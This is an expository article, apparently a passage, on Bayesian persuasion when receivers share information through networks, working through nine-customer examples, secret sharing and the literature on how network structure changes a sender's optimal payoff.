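# Bayesian persuasion when receivers share information through a network

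## Persuading receivers who do not talk to each other

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party, the *sender*, can influence the actions of others, the *receivers*, by choosing what they will learn. The sender could be a company deciding which tests to run on a new product before customers choose whether to buy it, or a prosecutor deciding which forensic tests to order before a trial. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the model for one sender and one receiver, with advertising, courts, lobbying, financial disclosure and political campaigns in mind. Their sender uses only information, not payments or threats, and the receiver knows that the sender chose the information out of self-interest. Later economists added more receivers, and then networks through which receivers share information. The benchmark for all of that work is the case in which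 receivers share nothing.

The *state* is the unknown fact that matters to the receivers. Here it is either good (the product works) or bad (it does not). The sender and receivers share a *prior*, the probability they give to the good state before anyone learns anything. The sender chooses an *experiment*, a rule that fixes, for each state, the probability of every combination of messages the receivers might get. (Kamenica and Gentzkow call this rule a signal.) *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) lists four steps in order: the sender commits to the experiment, the state is drawn at random, the messages go out, and each receiver updates and acts. Each receiver knows the experiment and their own message, so they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the *posterior*, their updated probability of the good state.

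### One receiver

A company wants a single customer to buy its product whether or not it is good. Her prior that the product is good is 1/3, and she buys if she thinks this probability is at least 1/2. If the company tells her nothing, her belief stays at 1/3 and she never buys. If it runs a test that reveals whether the product is good, she buys exactly when it is, which happens with probability 1/3.

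A test that errs only when the product is bad does better. It always produces the encouraging message in the good state. In the bad state it produces the encouraging message with probability 1/2 and the discouraging one otherwise. The probability of encouragement in the bad state, here 1/2, is the *slant* of the experiment. The probability that the product is good and the customer gets the encouraging message is 1/3, and the probability that it is bad and she gets that message is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. After encouragement, her posterior that the product is good is therefore 1/2, and she buys. The discouraging message comes only from the bad state, so it lowers her posterior to 0. She buys with probability 2/3, although she knows that two thirds of such products are bad.

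The company cannot raise the probability of a purchase above 2/3, because posteriors must average to the prior. In the example, 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. Suppose another experiment makes her buy with probability q. Her posterior is at least 1/2 when she buys and at least 0 when she does not, so the average posterior is at least q/2. Since that average must equal 1/3, q is at most 2/3. By the same reasoning, with a threshold of 1/2 and any prior below it, the probability of persuasion is at most twice the prior. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and the judge convicts 60 percent of the time.

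Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior, and they proved that every such distribution results from some experiment. The sender's best experiment can therefore be found on a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior. For the customer above, the payoff is 0 below 1/2 and 1 from 1/2 upwards. The lowest concave curve that never falls below this step rises in a straight line from the origin to a height of 1 at the posterior 1/2, then stays flat. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve, which is 2/3 when the prior is 1/3.

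Two features of the solution carry over to larger groups. First, a customer who refuses is certain that the product is bad. If she ever refused a good product, the company could encourage her more often when the product is good, which would add sales and make its message more credible. Second, a customer who buys thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad, so she is indifferent between buying and refusing. If she were more confident, the company could encourage her more often when the product is bad and she would still buy. The test therefore doesn't improve her choices. If she follows it, she is always right when the product is good and right half the time when it is bad, which is two times in three overall. She would be right just as often if she ignored the test and never bought.

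### What commitment is worth

Suppose instead that the company sees the state and can tell the customer anything, at no cost and with no way for her to check. Economists call this *cheap talk*, after a line of models that begins with Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982. The company would always send the encouraging message in the bad state. The customer expects this, so the message gives her no information and she never buys. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) treats the two models as opposite extremes. In the first, the sender can commit in advance to any experiment, while in the second it cannot commit at all and nobody can verify its information.

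How much the sender loses by giving up commitment and relying on cheap talk depends on the problem. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, solved the case of a sender who, like the company, wants the same thing in every state. They replace the concave curve with the lowest *quasiconcave* curve on or above the payoff graph, meaning one that never falls and then rises again. In the one-customer example the payoff steps up once and never comes down, so it is already quasiconcave. Its height at 1/3 is 0, so commitment is worth the full 2/3. When the receiver has more than two actions, cheap talk can benefit even such a sender, who gains credibility by making the favourable news vaguer than it could be.

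*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) also gives a quick test for whether commitment matters. Commitment adds nothing if some experiment without randomisation does as well as the best experiment under commitment. Commitment does matter for the company, because its experiment in effect picks the message at random in the bad state, and a sender free to choose the message afterwards would never stick to the random choice.

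Kamenica and Gentzkow give several settings where they think it is reasonable enough to assume that senders can bind themselves like this. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Drug companies must register the design of a clinical trial before they enrol patients. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy and stick to it. They also show that the sender may hide results without changing the outcome, provided the receiver knows which experiment the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender does show. For example, a customer who knows that a company ran a test can infer something from its failure to report the result.

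Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, drop even the assumption that the sender chooses its experiment publicly. The sender can privately run tests up to a random limit, and it discloses only the results it wants to, along with the design of each disclosed test. The receiver does not know how many tests were run. A sender whose preferences do not depend on the state can still reach the full-commitment payoff in equilibrium, as long as it can always run at least one test. It repeats a single test and shows one encouraging result if it gets any. Each test has to be stricter than under commitment because the receiver allows for hidden failures. For example, with a prior of 1/2 and a threshold of 3/4, a committed sender would choose a test with a 1/3 chance of an encouraging result in the bad state. If each test has an even chance of being the last, that chance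 falls to 1/5 per test, and repetition brings the overall chance back to 1/3. The result can fail if the sender is sometimes unable to run any test. Arieli and Stewart also report that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, in a related model with a stricter notion of equilibrium, found conditions under which the sender falls short of that payoff.

Even when the sender cannot commit, the model gives an upper bound on the sender's gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other communication game between the same two parties gives the sender a larger one.

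### Nine customers, five of them needed

With several receivers, the sender can either send everyone the same message (*public persuasion*) or send each receiver a separate message that the others do not see (*private persuasion*). In private persuasion, the sender may correlate the messages in any way.

*Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) gives the example of a company promoting new software to nine potential customers. The software will spread by itself once five of them adopt it, so five is the *critical mass*, the number who must take the sender's preferred action for the sender to succeed. The company gains nothing if fewer than five adopt, and nothing extra if more than five do. The prior is again 1/3, and each customer adopts if her posterior is at least 1/2.

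Public persuasion reduces to the single-customer problem. All nine customers start from the same prior and see the same message, so they reach the same posterior, and either all adopt or none do. The company's best public experiment has a slant of 1/2 and succeeds with probability 2/3, whether the critical mass is one adopter or all nine.

Making the messages private does not by itself help the company. If the company tosses a separate fair coin for each customer in the bad state and sends the encouraging message on heads, at least five of the nine customers get that message with probability exactly 1/2, and the company is back at 2/3. Independent private messages can even do worse than a public one. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) gives an example with a committee of three, where a proposal needs two votes to pass and the prior is 0.3. The proposal passes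 with probability 60 percent under a public experiment, about 58 percent under independent private messages, and 75 percent under well-correlated private messages.

We can find the best correlation by counting how many of the nine customers the company can persuade in each state. In the good state it should encourage everybody, which brings success there and makes the encouraging message as credible as possible. A customer follows that message only if, after seeing it, she considers the good state at least as likely as the bad one, which requires 1/3 to be at least 2/3 times her slant. So in the bad state the company can encourage each customer with probability at most 1/2, and can persuade at most 4.5 customers on average, however it correlates the messages.

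In the bad state, the company can persuade at most 4.5 customers on average, and it needs at least five at once to succeed. If it succeeds in that state with probability r, it persuades at least 5r customers on average, so r is at most 0.9. The company reaches this bound by never persuading more customers than it needs. In the bad state, with probability 0.9, it picks five of the nine at random, sends them the encouraging message and sends the other four the discouraging one. With the remaining probability of 0.1 it discourages all nine. Each customer is then encouraged in the bad state with probability 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2, the highest probability at which she still adopts when encouraged. Overall the company succeeds with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 14/15.

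In the bad state, public persuasion convinces the same 4.5 customers on average, but it convinces either all nine or none. It therefore succeeds only half the time, and when it does, it wins four more adopters than it needs. The private experiment avoids this surplus only because the encouraged customers never see the four discouraging messages, any one of which would prove to them that the software is bad, so it can fail when customers share their messages.

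Nothing in the count depends on these particular numbers. With n receivers, critical mass k and prior p, the sender can wrongly encourage each receiver with probability at most p/(1 − p). Multiply by n for the average number of persuasions in the bad state and divide by k for the probability of success there. Then

probability of success = p + (1 − p) × (n/k) × p/(1 − p) = p × (n + k)/k.

This holds as long as p is below k/(n + k). At or above that point, the sender can persuade enough receivers to reach the critical mass every time, even in the bad state. For nine customers and a critical mass of five, the cut-off is 5/14, or about 0.357, so a prior of 1/3 is only just below it. If the company needed only four adopters, it would always succeed. The table varies the critical mass for nine customers and a prior of 1/3.

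| Critical mass | Success in the bad state | Success overall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 16/21 ≈ 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 17/24 ≈ 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |

When the company needs everyone, private messages do no better than public ones. Under a bare majority, the multiplier (n + k)/k is close to 3 in large groups, so private persuasion can nearly triple the prior, while public persuasion can only double it.

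The formula is due to Kerman, Herings and Karos (2024), in *Persuading sincere and strategic voters*, the journal version of the 2020 paper. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi point out that it also follows from Arieli and Babichenko (2019), *Private Bayesian persuasion*, which lets the sender's payoff depend in more general ways on who adopts. Arieli (2017), in a talk also titled *Private Bayesian Persuasion*, had already listed a supermajority payoff, which is the critical-mass case, among those he and Babichenko had solved. Arieli and Babichenko also find that if each additional adopter is worth more to the sender than the last, the sender should correlate the encouraging messages as much as possible, which for identical customers means public persuasion. If the company earned a fixed sum per adopter, correlation would make no difference, because 4.5 persuasions would earn the same in any grouping.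 Private messages are so valuable in the software example because the company's whole payoff comes from the fifth adopter and further adopters add nothing.

### Sincere choice and ties

The calculation takes for granted that each receiver does whatever suits the state she thinks more likely. Economists call this *sincere* choice. For the software customers it needs no defence. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi give each receiver a payoff of 1 if her own action matches the state and 0 otherwise, so what the other eight do is of no concern to her. (Customers who like software better when others use it too would need a different payoff.)

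Voters are different because they care which side wins. Suppose the nine receivers are voters, a proposal needs five votes to pass, and the sender uses the experiment that succeeds with probability 14/15. When the others vote sincerely, a voter who has received the encouraging message can work out when her vote matters. If the state is good, all nine voters received that message, and the proposal passes without her vote. If the state is bad, exactly five did, and her vote decides. Her vote therefore matters only in the bad state, when she should vote no. She gets the right outcome with probability 1/2 if she follows the message and with certainty if she votes against it. Because of this *swing voter's curse*, sincere voting is not an equilibrium under the sender's best private experiment, except when the proposal needs unanimity.

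Kerman, Herings and Karos show that the sender can fix this with a small loss by encouraging six voters in the bad state instead of five, so that no single vote decides the result and nobody gains by deviating. The sender can still persuade an average of 4.5 voters in the bad state, but now does so in groups of six, which gives success with probability 0.75 in that state and 5/6 overall. In general, k + 1 replaces k and the formula becomes p × (n + k + 1)/(k + 1). The loss shrinks as the group grows. With 99 voters and a majority of 50, the sender's probability of success falls from about 0.993 to 0.980. Without the requirement of sincere voting, the sender could in principle do better, since there is an equilibrium in which everyone votes yes whatever the message and no single voter can change the result. The 2024 paper sets this equilibrium aside as unappealing.

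The other convention is that a receiver who is indifferent between acting and not acting will act. This matters because, under the best experiment, an encouraged receiver's belief is exactly 1/2, which leaves her indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow adopt the rule partly for convenience, since it guarantees that a best experiment exists. It changes the results very little. If customers at exactly 1/2 refused, the company could lower each customer's slant from 0.50 to 0.49, which would raise the posterior after an encouraging message to about 0.505. Public persuasion would then succeed with probability 0.66 and private persuasion with probability 0.92, and smaller reductions would bring these probabilities as close to 2/3 and 14/15 as the company liked.

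## Ways in which receivers share what they learn

The software company's best private experiment works only if its nine customers keep their messages to themselves. Economists use a *network*, a set of people and links between pairs of them, to describe who passes information to whom. A network's links can be either undirected, carrying information both ways, as between friends, or directed, carrying it one way, as from an employee to a supervisor. Two people with a direct link are *neighbours*, and a chain of links from one person to another is a *path*. In the *empty network* nobody is linked, and in the *complete network* everyone is linked to everyone else. An *information spillover* occurs when information meant for one receiver reaches another through the network.

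### What travels along a link

In the model of Kerman and colleagues, each receiver sees only her own message and those of her direct neighbours. If two of the nine customers are friends and only one of them gets the encouraging message, both learn from the other's discouraging message that the software is bad, and the company loses a customer it had counted on. The model also covers messages that travel two steps, because one can redraw the network by adding a link between people who are two steps apart. Liporace (2021), in *Persuasion in Networks*, also lets neighbours see each other's messages, but her receivers start from different priors.

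Messages can also travel to the end of every path, as Galperti and Perego (2025) assume in *Games with information constraints*. In a ring of nine friends, each person sees three messages if messages travel only one step, but all nine if they travel the whole path, as if the sender had spoken publicly. With path-wide sharing, information can stay private only if some people cannot hear from some others, so Galperti and Perego use directed links.

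Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, represent both one-step and path-wide sharing in the same format. Their sender speaks through several channels, and a table records which receivers observe each channel. Under one-step sharing, each receiver has a channel that she and her neighbours observe. Under path-wide sharing, each person the sender speaks to has a channel that she and everybody further down the path observe.

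Links may also work only some of the time. In *Persuasion on Networks*, Egorov and Sonin let information pass between people with a certain probability, and a receiver can pay for direct access to be sure of getting it. Galperti and Perego draw the whole network at random in *Information Systems* (2020), an earlier version of their work.

Receivers may exchange beliefs instead of messages, and they can learn much less that way. Suppose the sender tosses a fair coin and shows Ann the result. Bob sees the same side as Ann if the state is good and the opposite side if it is bad. Neither learns anything about the state from their own message, since each sees heads half the time in either state. If they show each other their messages, they learn the state for certain. If they only tell each other how likely they think the good state is, both report the prior and learn nothing. Galperti and Perego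 (2019) point out in *Belief Meddling in Social Networks* that if people truthfully report their beliefs about both the state and everybody's messages, over enough rounds, the result is the same as path-wide sharing of messages.

Finally, a receiver may pass a message on if and only if it persuades her to take the sender's preferred action, as in *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang 2024). A receiver who hears nothing then cannot tell whether the sender stayed silent or the message stopped before reaching her.

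These models also differ in who knows the network and in whether sharing is a choice.

| Model | Who knows the network | Do receivers choose whether to share? |
|---|---|---|
| Kerman and colleagues | The sender knows every link | No |
| Liporace | The sender knows only how many links people have | No |
| Galperti and Perego, fixed network | Everybody | No |
| Galperti and Perego, random network | Everybody knows the odds; each receiver also knows her own sources and whom she passes information to | No |
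| Egorov and Sonin | Everybody knows the links, but not which will work | No, but they choose whether to buy access |
| Zhang | Nobody fully; each receiver knows her own number of links | No, they follow a fixed rule |

Sharing is a choice in some related work. Laurent Mathevet and Ina Taneva study organisations whose members decide what to pass down the hierarchy. In *Revealing information -- or not -- in a social network of traders* (2026), a link from one trader to another lets the first pass on what she learns but does not require her to.

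Most authors on persuasion avoid modeling receivers' messages to each other as cheap talk, for a technical reason that Galperti and Perego explain. With cheap talk, there is always an equilibrium in which the receivers ignore each other. Models of persuasion usually assume that the receivers settle on the equilibrium the sender likes best. That could well be this one, in which case the model would have no spillovers.

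Galperti and Perego also have a more positive argument for automatic sharing. If the sender can speak to every receiver directly, path-wide sharing is the worst case it can face. The sender could give each receiver, at the start, every message that might reach her along a path, so that nothing she heard later would be new to her, whatever her neighbours chose to say. It can therefore guarantee itself the path-wide payoff under any form of communication on the same network. The guarantee fails when the sender needs go-betweens, because a go-between who keeps quiet can leave it worse off than under automatic sharing.

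### Watching what others do, and caring about it

Receivers who see only each other's actions can learn much less than receivers who see each other's messages. In the theory of *information cascades*, which Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out in 1992, people decide one after another and see only what earlier people did. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each customer has an independent private hint that is right two times in three. If the product is bad, there is a 1/9 chance that the first two customers both get a wrong hint and buy it. The third customer infers two encouraging hints from their purchases. Even if her own hint is discouraging, the count is two to one, so she buys. Her purchase reveals nothing about her hint, so everybody after her is in the same position and buys as well. If customers showed each other their hints instead,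 the hundredth customer would have a hundred of them and would almost certainly choose correctly.

Kerman and colleagues note that cascades and persuasion through networks can both lead fully rational people to the wrong choice. In a cascade, the error comes from the order in which people act, and nobody designs the information. Under persuasion, a sender chooses the messages knowing that receivers will share them, and the receivers act only after sharing. Researchers separately study which network is best for observing others. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) finds that when people observe fewer of their predecessors, their actions depend less on one another and respond more to their own private information.

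A link may also mean that two people care about each other's actions, whether or not they talk, though the nine software customers have no such links. Candogan (2022) studies this case in *Persuasion in Networks*, the same main title that Liporace and Zhang use for models of sharing. His sender gives everybody the same public message, so there is nothing left to share. Each person has more reason to act when her neighbours act. Suppose a file-sharing program is worth installing only if at least two friends install it too. The most people who can adopt it together are then the largest group in which everybody has at least two friends inside the group, which network theorists call a *core*. Better news about the program lowers the number of friends each person needs, so adoption rises in jumps as the public belief improves.

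### Seeds, and why recommendations stop working

Galperti and Perego's model allows both kinds of link, because the receivers play a game in which their payoffs may depend on each other's actions. Before the game, the sender can give messages only to certain people, the *seeds*. Every message then travels along all directed paths, so if a path leads from Ann to Bob, he learns her message, and she is one of his *sources*. Galperti and Perego ask which outcomes are feasible, meaning which patterns of behaviour can arise in equilibrium for at least one experiment. The answer is useful to a sender looking for its best option and to an analyst who knows who reports to whom in a company but not what news people receive.

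Without seeds and spillovers, economists would use the *revelation principle*, which says that the sender loses nothing by sending only recommended actions. Suppose a customer would buy after either of two different test reports. The sender can replace both reports with the message "buy". After each report, she thought the product at least as likely to be good as bad, so she still thinks so when she knows only that one of the two came up. *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (2019) gives the general condition that each receiver, after getting a recommendation, must prefer the recommended plan to any other. Economists call such recommendations *obedient*. The principle lets the sender check a list of linear inequalities instead of searching over every possible message.

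The principle requires the sender to communicate with each receiver privately and directly. Galperti and Perego use the game of matching pennies to show what happens without privacy. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses at random with equal odds. A sender could toss a coin for each player and privately recommend the result. But if the players see each other's recommendations, one of them always wants to disobey. The sender therefore has to recommend that each player choose at random.

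Indirect contact causes a deeper problem, because some outcomes cannot be produced by recommendations alone. Suppose the state is the result of two fair coin tosses, and everybody wants to guess both. The seeds are Ann and Bob, who both report to Carla. If the sender tells Ann the first toss and Bob the second, Carla alone learns both and guesses both correctly. No system of recommendations can produce this outcome. The sender would have to send Carla's recommendation through Ann or Bob, and whoever carried it would learn both results and change their own guess.

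### How Galperti and Perego repair the principle

The repair builds on the matching-coins trick, a simple case of *secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir introduced in 1979. The sender can split a recommendation for Carla into two halves, each meaningless without the other, and give one to Ann and one to Bob. Only Carla gets both halves, so the sender can in effect send her a private message.

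This fails if Bob also reports to Ann, because Ann then hears both halves and always knows whatever Carla knows. Galperti and Perego therefore add a link from Carla to Ann. They add a link from one person to another whenever the second hears from every seed that the first hears from. They prove that adding all these links and then letting the sender speak directly to everybody leaves the feasible outcomes unchanged. They treat the splitting of messages as a device for the proof, though in the 2020 version they compare it with "dog whistling" in politics, where only part of the audience can decode a phrase.

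Once every receiver counts as a seed, it is again enough to consider recommendations, but they must meet a stricter condition. Each receiver must be willing to follow her recommendation when she knows both it and the recommendations to all her sources in the enlarged network. Galperti and Perego call this condition *spillover-robust obedience* and prove that an outcome is feasible if and only if it satisfies the condition. The recommendations may have to include random choices, as in matching pennies, which can make the calculation hard. Definite recommendations are enough when each receiver's payoff depends only on her own action and the state, as for the software customers.

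### Three people in a line

Suppose information flows from Ann to Bob and from Bob to Carla. If Ann is the only seed, Bob and Carla learn everything through her. The rule adds every missing link, and all three always have the same information, so the sender can achieve no more than with a public message. If all three are seeds, the rule adds no links. The sender can inform Carla without informing Ann, but anything it tells Ann also reaches Carla.

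Now suppose the company needs two of these three people to adopt, and the prior is 1/3. If the three shared nothing, the formula for private persuasion would give a success probability of 5/6. In the line, the probability falls to 2/3, even if the company can speak to all three. Whenever the company succeeds, someone in the line is the second to adopt. She knows what the people before her are doing, so she knows that the critical mass has been reached. She adopts only if she thinks the good state is at least as likely as the bad one, so the good state must be at least as likely as the bad one on average across all successes. Success in the good state has probability at most 1/3, so success in the bad state does too, and the total is at most 2/3. The same argument holds for a line of any length and any critical mass, so path-wide sharing along a line always reduces the company's payoff to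 the public payoff.

For other aims, the better pair of seeds depends on what the sender wants to achieve. With Ann and Bob as seeds, the sender can tell Bob and Carla something that Ann does not know, but Carla never knows more than Bob. With Ann and Carla as seeds, the sender can tell Carla something that the others do not know, but Bob never knows more than Ann.

### Which networks and seeds leave the sender more room

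Galperti and Perego generalize this comparison into a ranking. They call one combination of network and seeds *more connected* than another if, once the extra links are in place, each person has at least the sources she has in the other. They prove that, whatever game people play, every outcome possible under the more connected combination is also possible under the other, and that no other comparison has this property. In the line, having Ann as the only seed is the most connected arrangement and allows the sender the fewest outcomes, while having three seeds allows the most.

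In this model, an extra link can only reduce what the sender can achieve if it reaches everybody directly, but may help if it does not. Suppose Ann and Bob are the seeds and only Ann reports to Carla, so Carla and Ann always know the same things. If Bob also reports to Carla, the sender can use secret sharing to tell Carla something that Ann does not know. In the model of Kerman and colleagues, where receivers see only their neighbours' messages, extra links can help even a sender who reaches everybody.

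The same ranking compares groups of seeds. One group is more *impactful* than another if seeding it allows every outcome that seeding the other does, in every game. This differs from the usual measures of importance in a network. Galperti and Perego give an example of two people who are equally impactful although one has higher Bonacich centrality, a standard score that gives more weight to links to well-connected people.

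### An organisation with two divisions

Galperti and Perego apply the theory to a manager who wants as much effort as possible from two divisions. The manager can impose a firewall between them, full transparency or one-way reporting, but must choose without knowing what news either division will receive. Each division chooses whether to make an effort, which earns it a bonus of 1. The model subtracts 2 for the burden of effort in a hostile environment. In a benign one, it subtracts 0.2 for the division with the easier task and 0.5 for the division with the harder task. If both make an effort, each also loses 0.19 because each likes to stand out.

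The table gives the expected number of divisions that make an effort. When the environment is equally likely to be benign or hostile, neither division makes an effort without news, so the worst case is 0 under every design and only the best case varies. When it is benign with probability 5/6, both make an effort without news, so the best case is 2 under every design and only the worst case varies.

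| Design | Best case, benign with probability 1/2 | Worst case, benign with probability 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| Easier task reports to harder | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| Harder task reports to easier | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| Full transparency | 1.26 | 1.19 |

A manager who hopes for the best case should choose the firewall, which allows the most outcomes, and one who fears the worst case should choose full transparency, which allows the fewest. Under both priors, one-way reporting works better when the division with the easier task reports to the one with the harder task. This is because it takes stronger good news to persuade a division to take on a harder task, and stronger news constrains the other division more when it leaks.

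## How the sender's payoff changes with the network

Kerman and colleagues show that the software company is less likely to succeed when some of its nine customers start comparing messages, but its chance of success returns to its original level when they compare messages more widely.

### The neighbour-sharing model

In Kerman and colleagues' model, n receivers sit in a fixed network whose links carry messages both ways. Each receiver updates by Bayes' rule on her own message and those of her direct neighbours, and takes the sender's preferred action if her posterior is at least 1/2. The sender knows every link and needs at least k receivers to take that action. They assume that k is at least half of n and that the prior is below k/(n + k). At or above that prior, a sender facing isolated receivers would always succeed.

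The *value* of a network is the highest probability of success that the sender can reach on it with any experiment. The sender designs the experiment for the network, which makes a large difference. Suppose eight of the nine customers form four pairs of friends, but the company uses the experiment it designed for isolated customers. In the bad state, that experiment encourages five customers picked at random. A paired customer adopts only if her friend is also encouraged, so the company succeeds in that state only if the five are two whole pairs and the customer without a friend. Only six of the 126 ways to pick five customers meet this condition. The company's overall probability of success falls from 14/15 to about 0.36, barely more than the 1/3 it would get by telling everybody the truth. It can do far better with an experiment designed for the pairs.

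### Two bounds for every network

The sender can never do better on a network than with isolated receivers. For any experiment on any network, the sender could draw the same messages for isolated receivers and privately send each one her own message and those she would have seen from her neighbours. Each receiver would then have the same information as on the network, so she would form the same posterior and take the same action, and the sender would succeed in the same cases. The value of the empty network, p × (n + k)/k, is therefore an upper bound for all networks. The sender cannot always replicate an experiment for isolated receivers on a network, because a receiver sees her neighbours' messages whether or not the sender wants her to.

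Public persuasion gives the lower bound on the sender's optimal payoff. If the sender gives everybody the same message, receivers learn nothing from their neighbours, so the sender succeeds with probability 2p on every network. On the complete network the sender can do no better, because all the receivers see all the messages, reach the same posterior and act alike.

For the nine customers, every network has a value between 2/3 and 14/15. If the company needed all nine, the two bounds would coincide and the network would make no difference. Kerman and colleagues point out that receivers who could form links for free would form the complete network, because the sender can mislead them least there.

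Adding links to the empty network eventually produces the complete one, so the value must fall somewhere along the way. Kerman and colleagues call a sequence of networks, each made by adding links to the one before, *monotonic* if the value never rises along it.

The copying argument helps to calculate values in between. The company can copy anything it does on a network to isolated customers, so the limit for isolated customers holds on every network. In the bad state, it can persuade each customer at most half the time, and so at most 4.5 customers on average. Links can still restrict which customers the company can persuade together, which affects how much of its persuasion is wasted.

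### Four pairs and a single customer

Suppose again that eight customers form four pairs and the ninth has no links. Ann and Bob, who form one pair, see the same two messages, so they reach the same posterior and act alike, whatever the company sends them. Kerman and colleagues prove that the sender loses nothing by sending the same message to any two receivers who see the same messages, because it can put in both messages all the information it would have split between them.

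The paired customers therefore adopt in even numbers. To get exactly five adopters, the company needs two pairs and the single customer. Without the single customer it needs three pairs, which makes six adopters, one more than necessary. The company would prefer groups of five every time, but in the bad state it can persuade the single customer at most half the time.

Its best experiment encourages everybody in the good state and does one of three things in the bad state:

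- With probability 1/2, it encourages the single customer and two pairs picked at random, which gives five adopters.
- With probability 1/3, it encourages three pairs picked at random, which gives six.
- With probability 1/6, it encourages nobody.

In the bad state, each pair gets the encouraging message with probability 1/2 × 2/4 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and so does the single customer. All of them therefore adopt when they get that message. The company succeeds with probability 5/6 in the bad state and 1/3 + 2/3 × 5/6 = 8/9 overall.

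No other experiment does better on this network. Let a be the probability that the company succeeds in the bad state with the single customer's help, and b the probability that it succeeds without that help. The first kind of success requires persuading at least two pairs, and the second at least three. The company can persuade each of the four pairs at most half the time, which is at most two pairs on average, so 2a + 3b is at most 2. Then a + b is at most (2 + a)/3. Since a is at most 1/2, a + b is at most 5/6.

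The company still persuades 4.5 customers on average in the bad state, as it did when they were isolated, but one time in three it now persuades a sixth customer it does not need.

### Nine customers in a circle

Number the customers from 1 to 9 so that the existing pairs are 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 8 and 9, and customer 7 has no links. Add five links to join the customers in a circle in numerical order, with customer 9 linked to customer 1. Every customer now sees three messages, whereas before the paired customers saw two and customer 7 saw one. It seems that the company can only be worse off.

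The sender can again get a payoff of 14/15. In the good state, it sends everybody the encouraging message. In the bad state, with probability 0.9, it picks two adjacent customers at random, sends them the discouraging message and sends the other seven the encouraging one. With probability 0.1, it sends all nine the discouraging message.

Suppose the company picks customers 3 and 4 to receive discouraging messages. Customers 2, 3, 4 and 5 then all see at least one. Since the company sends such messages only when the software is bad, these four know it is bad and refuse. Customers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 1 each see three encouraging messages.

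These five adopt. Customer 7, for example, sees the messages of customers 6, 7 and 8. Of the nine adjacent pairs that the company might pick, four include at least one of them (5 and 6, 6 and 7, 7 and 8, 8 and 9) and five do not. She therefore sees three encouraging messages with probability 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2 in the bad state, and always in the good state. Her posterior that the state is good is then (1/3)/(1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2, just enough for her to adopt. The same holds for every other customer, so in the bad state the company gets exactly five adopters with probability 0.9.

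With isolated customers, the company had to send four discouraging messages and was left with five adopters. On the circle it sends only two, and each reaches one more customer through a link, so there are still five adopters. The circle also removes the constraint that paired customers act alike. Customers 5 and 6 used to see the same messages, but now customer 5 also sees customer 4's message and customer 6 also sees customer 7's. When the company picks 3 and 4, customer 5 therefore refuses and customer 6 adopts. More generally, Babichenko and colleagues proved that a network doesn't lower the sender's payoff if no receiver sees everything that another receiver sees.

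On the complete network, with 36 links, the company is back to public persuasion.

| Network of nine customers | Links | Success in the bad state | Success overall | Overall success as a multiple of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0.90 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 | 2.80 |
| Four pairs and a single | 4 | 0.83 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 | 2.67 |
| Circle | 9 | 0.90 | 14/15 ≈ 0.93 | 2.80 |
| Complete | 36 | 0.50 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 2.00 |

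The value falls, rises and falls again as links are added. The multiples in the last column are the same for any prior below 5/14, so this pattern is not specific to the prior of 1/3. On all four networks the company always succeeds when the software is good, so its entire gain from the five extra links comes from succeeding more often when the software is bad. The rise from 8/9 to 14/15 is modest, but the swings are larger in smaller groups.

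If the nine receivers are voters who care which side wins, the sender has to aim for six votes instead of five to make sincere voting an equilibrium. Kerman and Tenev (2022) note in *Persuading Communicating Voters* that the extra vote makes no crucial difference to their results, and the nine-person example supports this. A sender aiming for six votes succeeds with probability 5/6 when the voters are isolated. When eight of them form pairs, six votes require three pairs, with or without the single voter, so the probability drops to 7/9. On the circle, one discouraging message reaches three voters and leaves six, so the probability is again 5/6.

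### How general the circle result is

The nine-customer example already appears in a 2024 working paper, Kerman and Tenev's *Pitfalls of Information Spillovers in Persuasion*, which considers only critical masses of a bare majority. The paper shows that if nobody in a network has more than one link, either the sender already does as well as with isolated receivers, or it would gain if the receivers were linked in a circle. For example, if four customers are in two pairs and two must adopt, the company does as well as with isolated customers, because it can persuade one whole pair or the other, with no more adopters than it needs. The paper also covers stars, groups in which one person has links to all the others and the others have none among themselves. If a star has more than k members and some receivers are outside it, adding the right links helps the sender. The 2025 version, with Zabarnyi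 as a third author, covers any critical mass of at least half the receivers. It also extends the result on stars to groups with several leaders or several layers, and adds results on networks made of larger separate groups.

The circle experiment also works for other numbers. With n receivers, the sender discourages n − k − 2 adjacent people, two more hear of it from them, and k remain. This requires k to be less than n − 2. If the company needed seven of the nine customers, it would want only two people to learn the truth, but even a single discouraging message on a circle reaches three. The theorem of Babichenko and colleagues covers such cases too, since it implies that the sender can match the isolated value on every circle of more than three people. The experiment behind that theorem needs more than two kinds of message. (A circle of three is a complete network, so there the sender is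 left with public persuasion.)

### One link at a time

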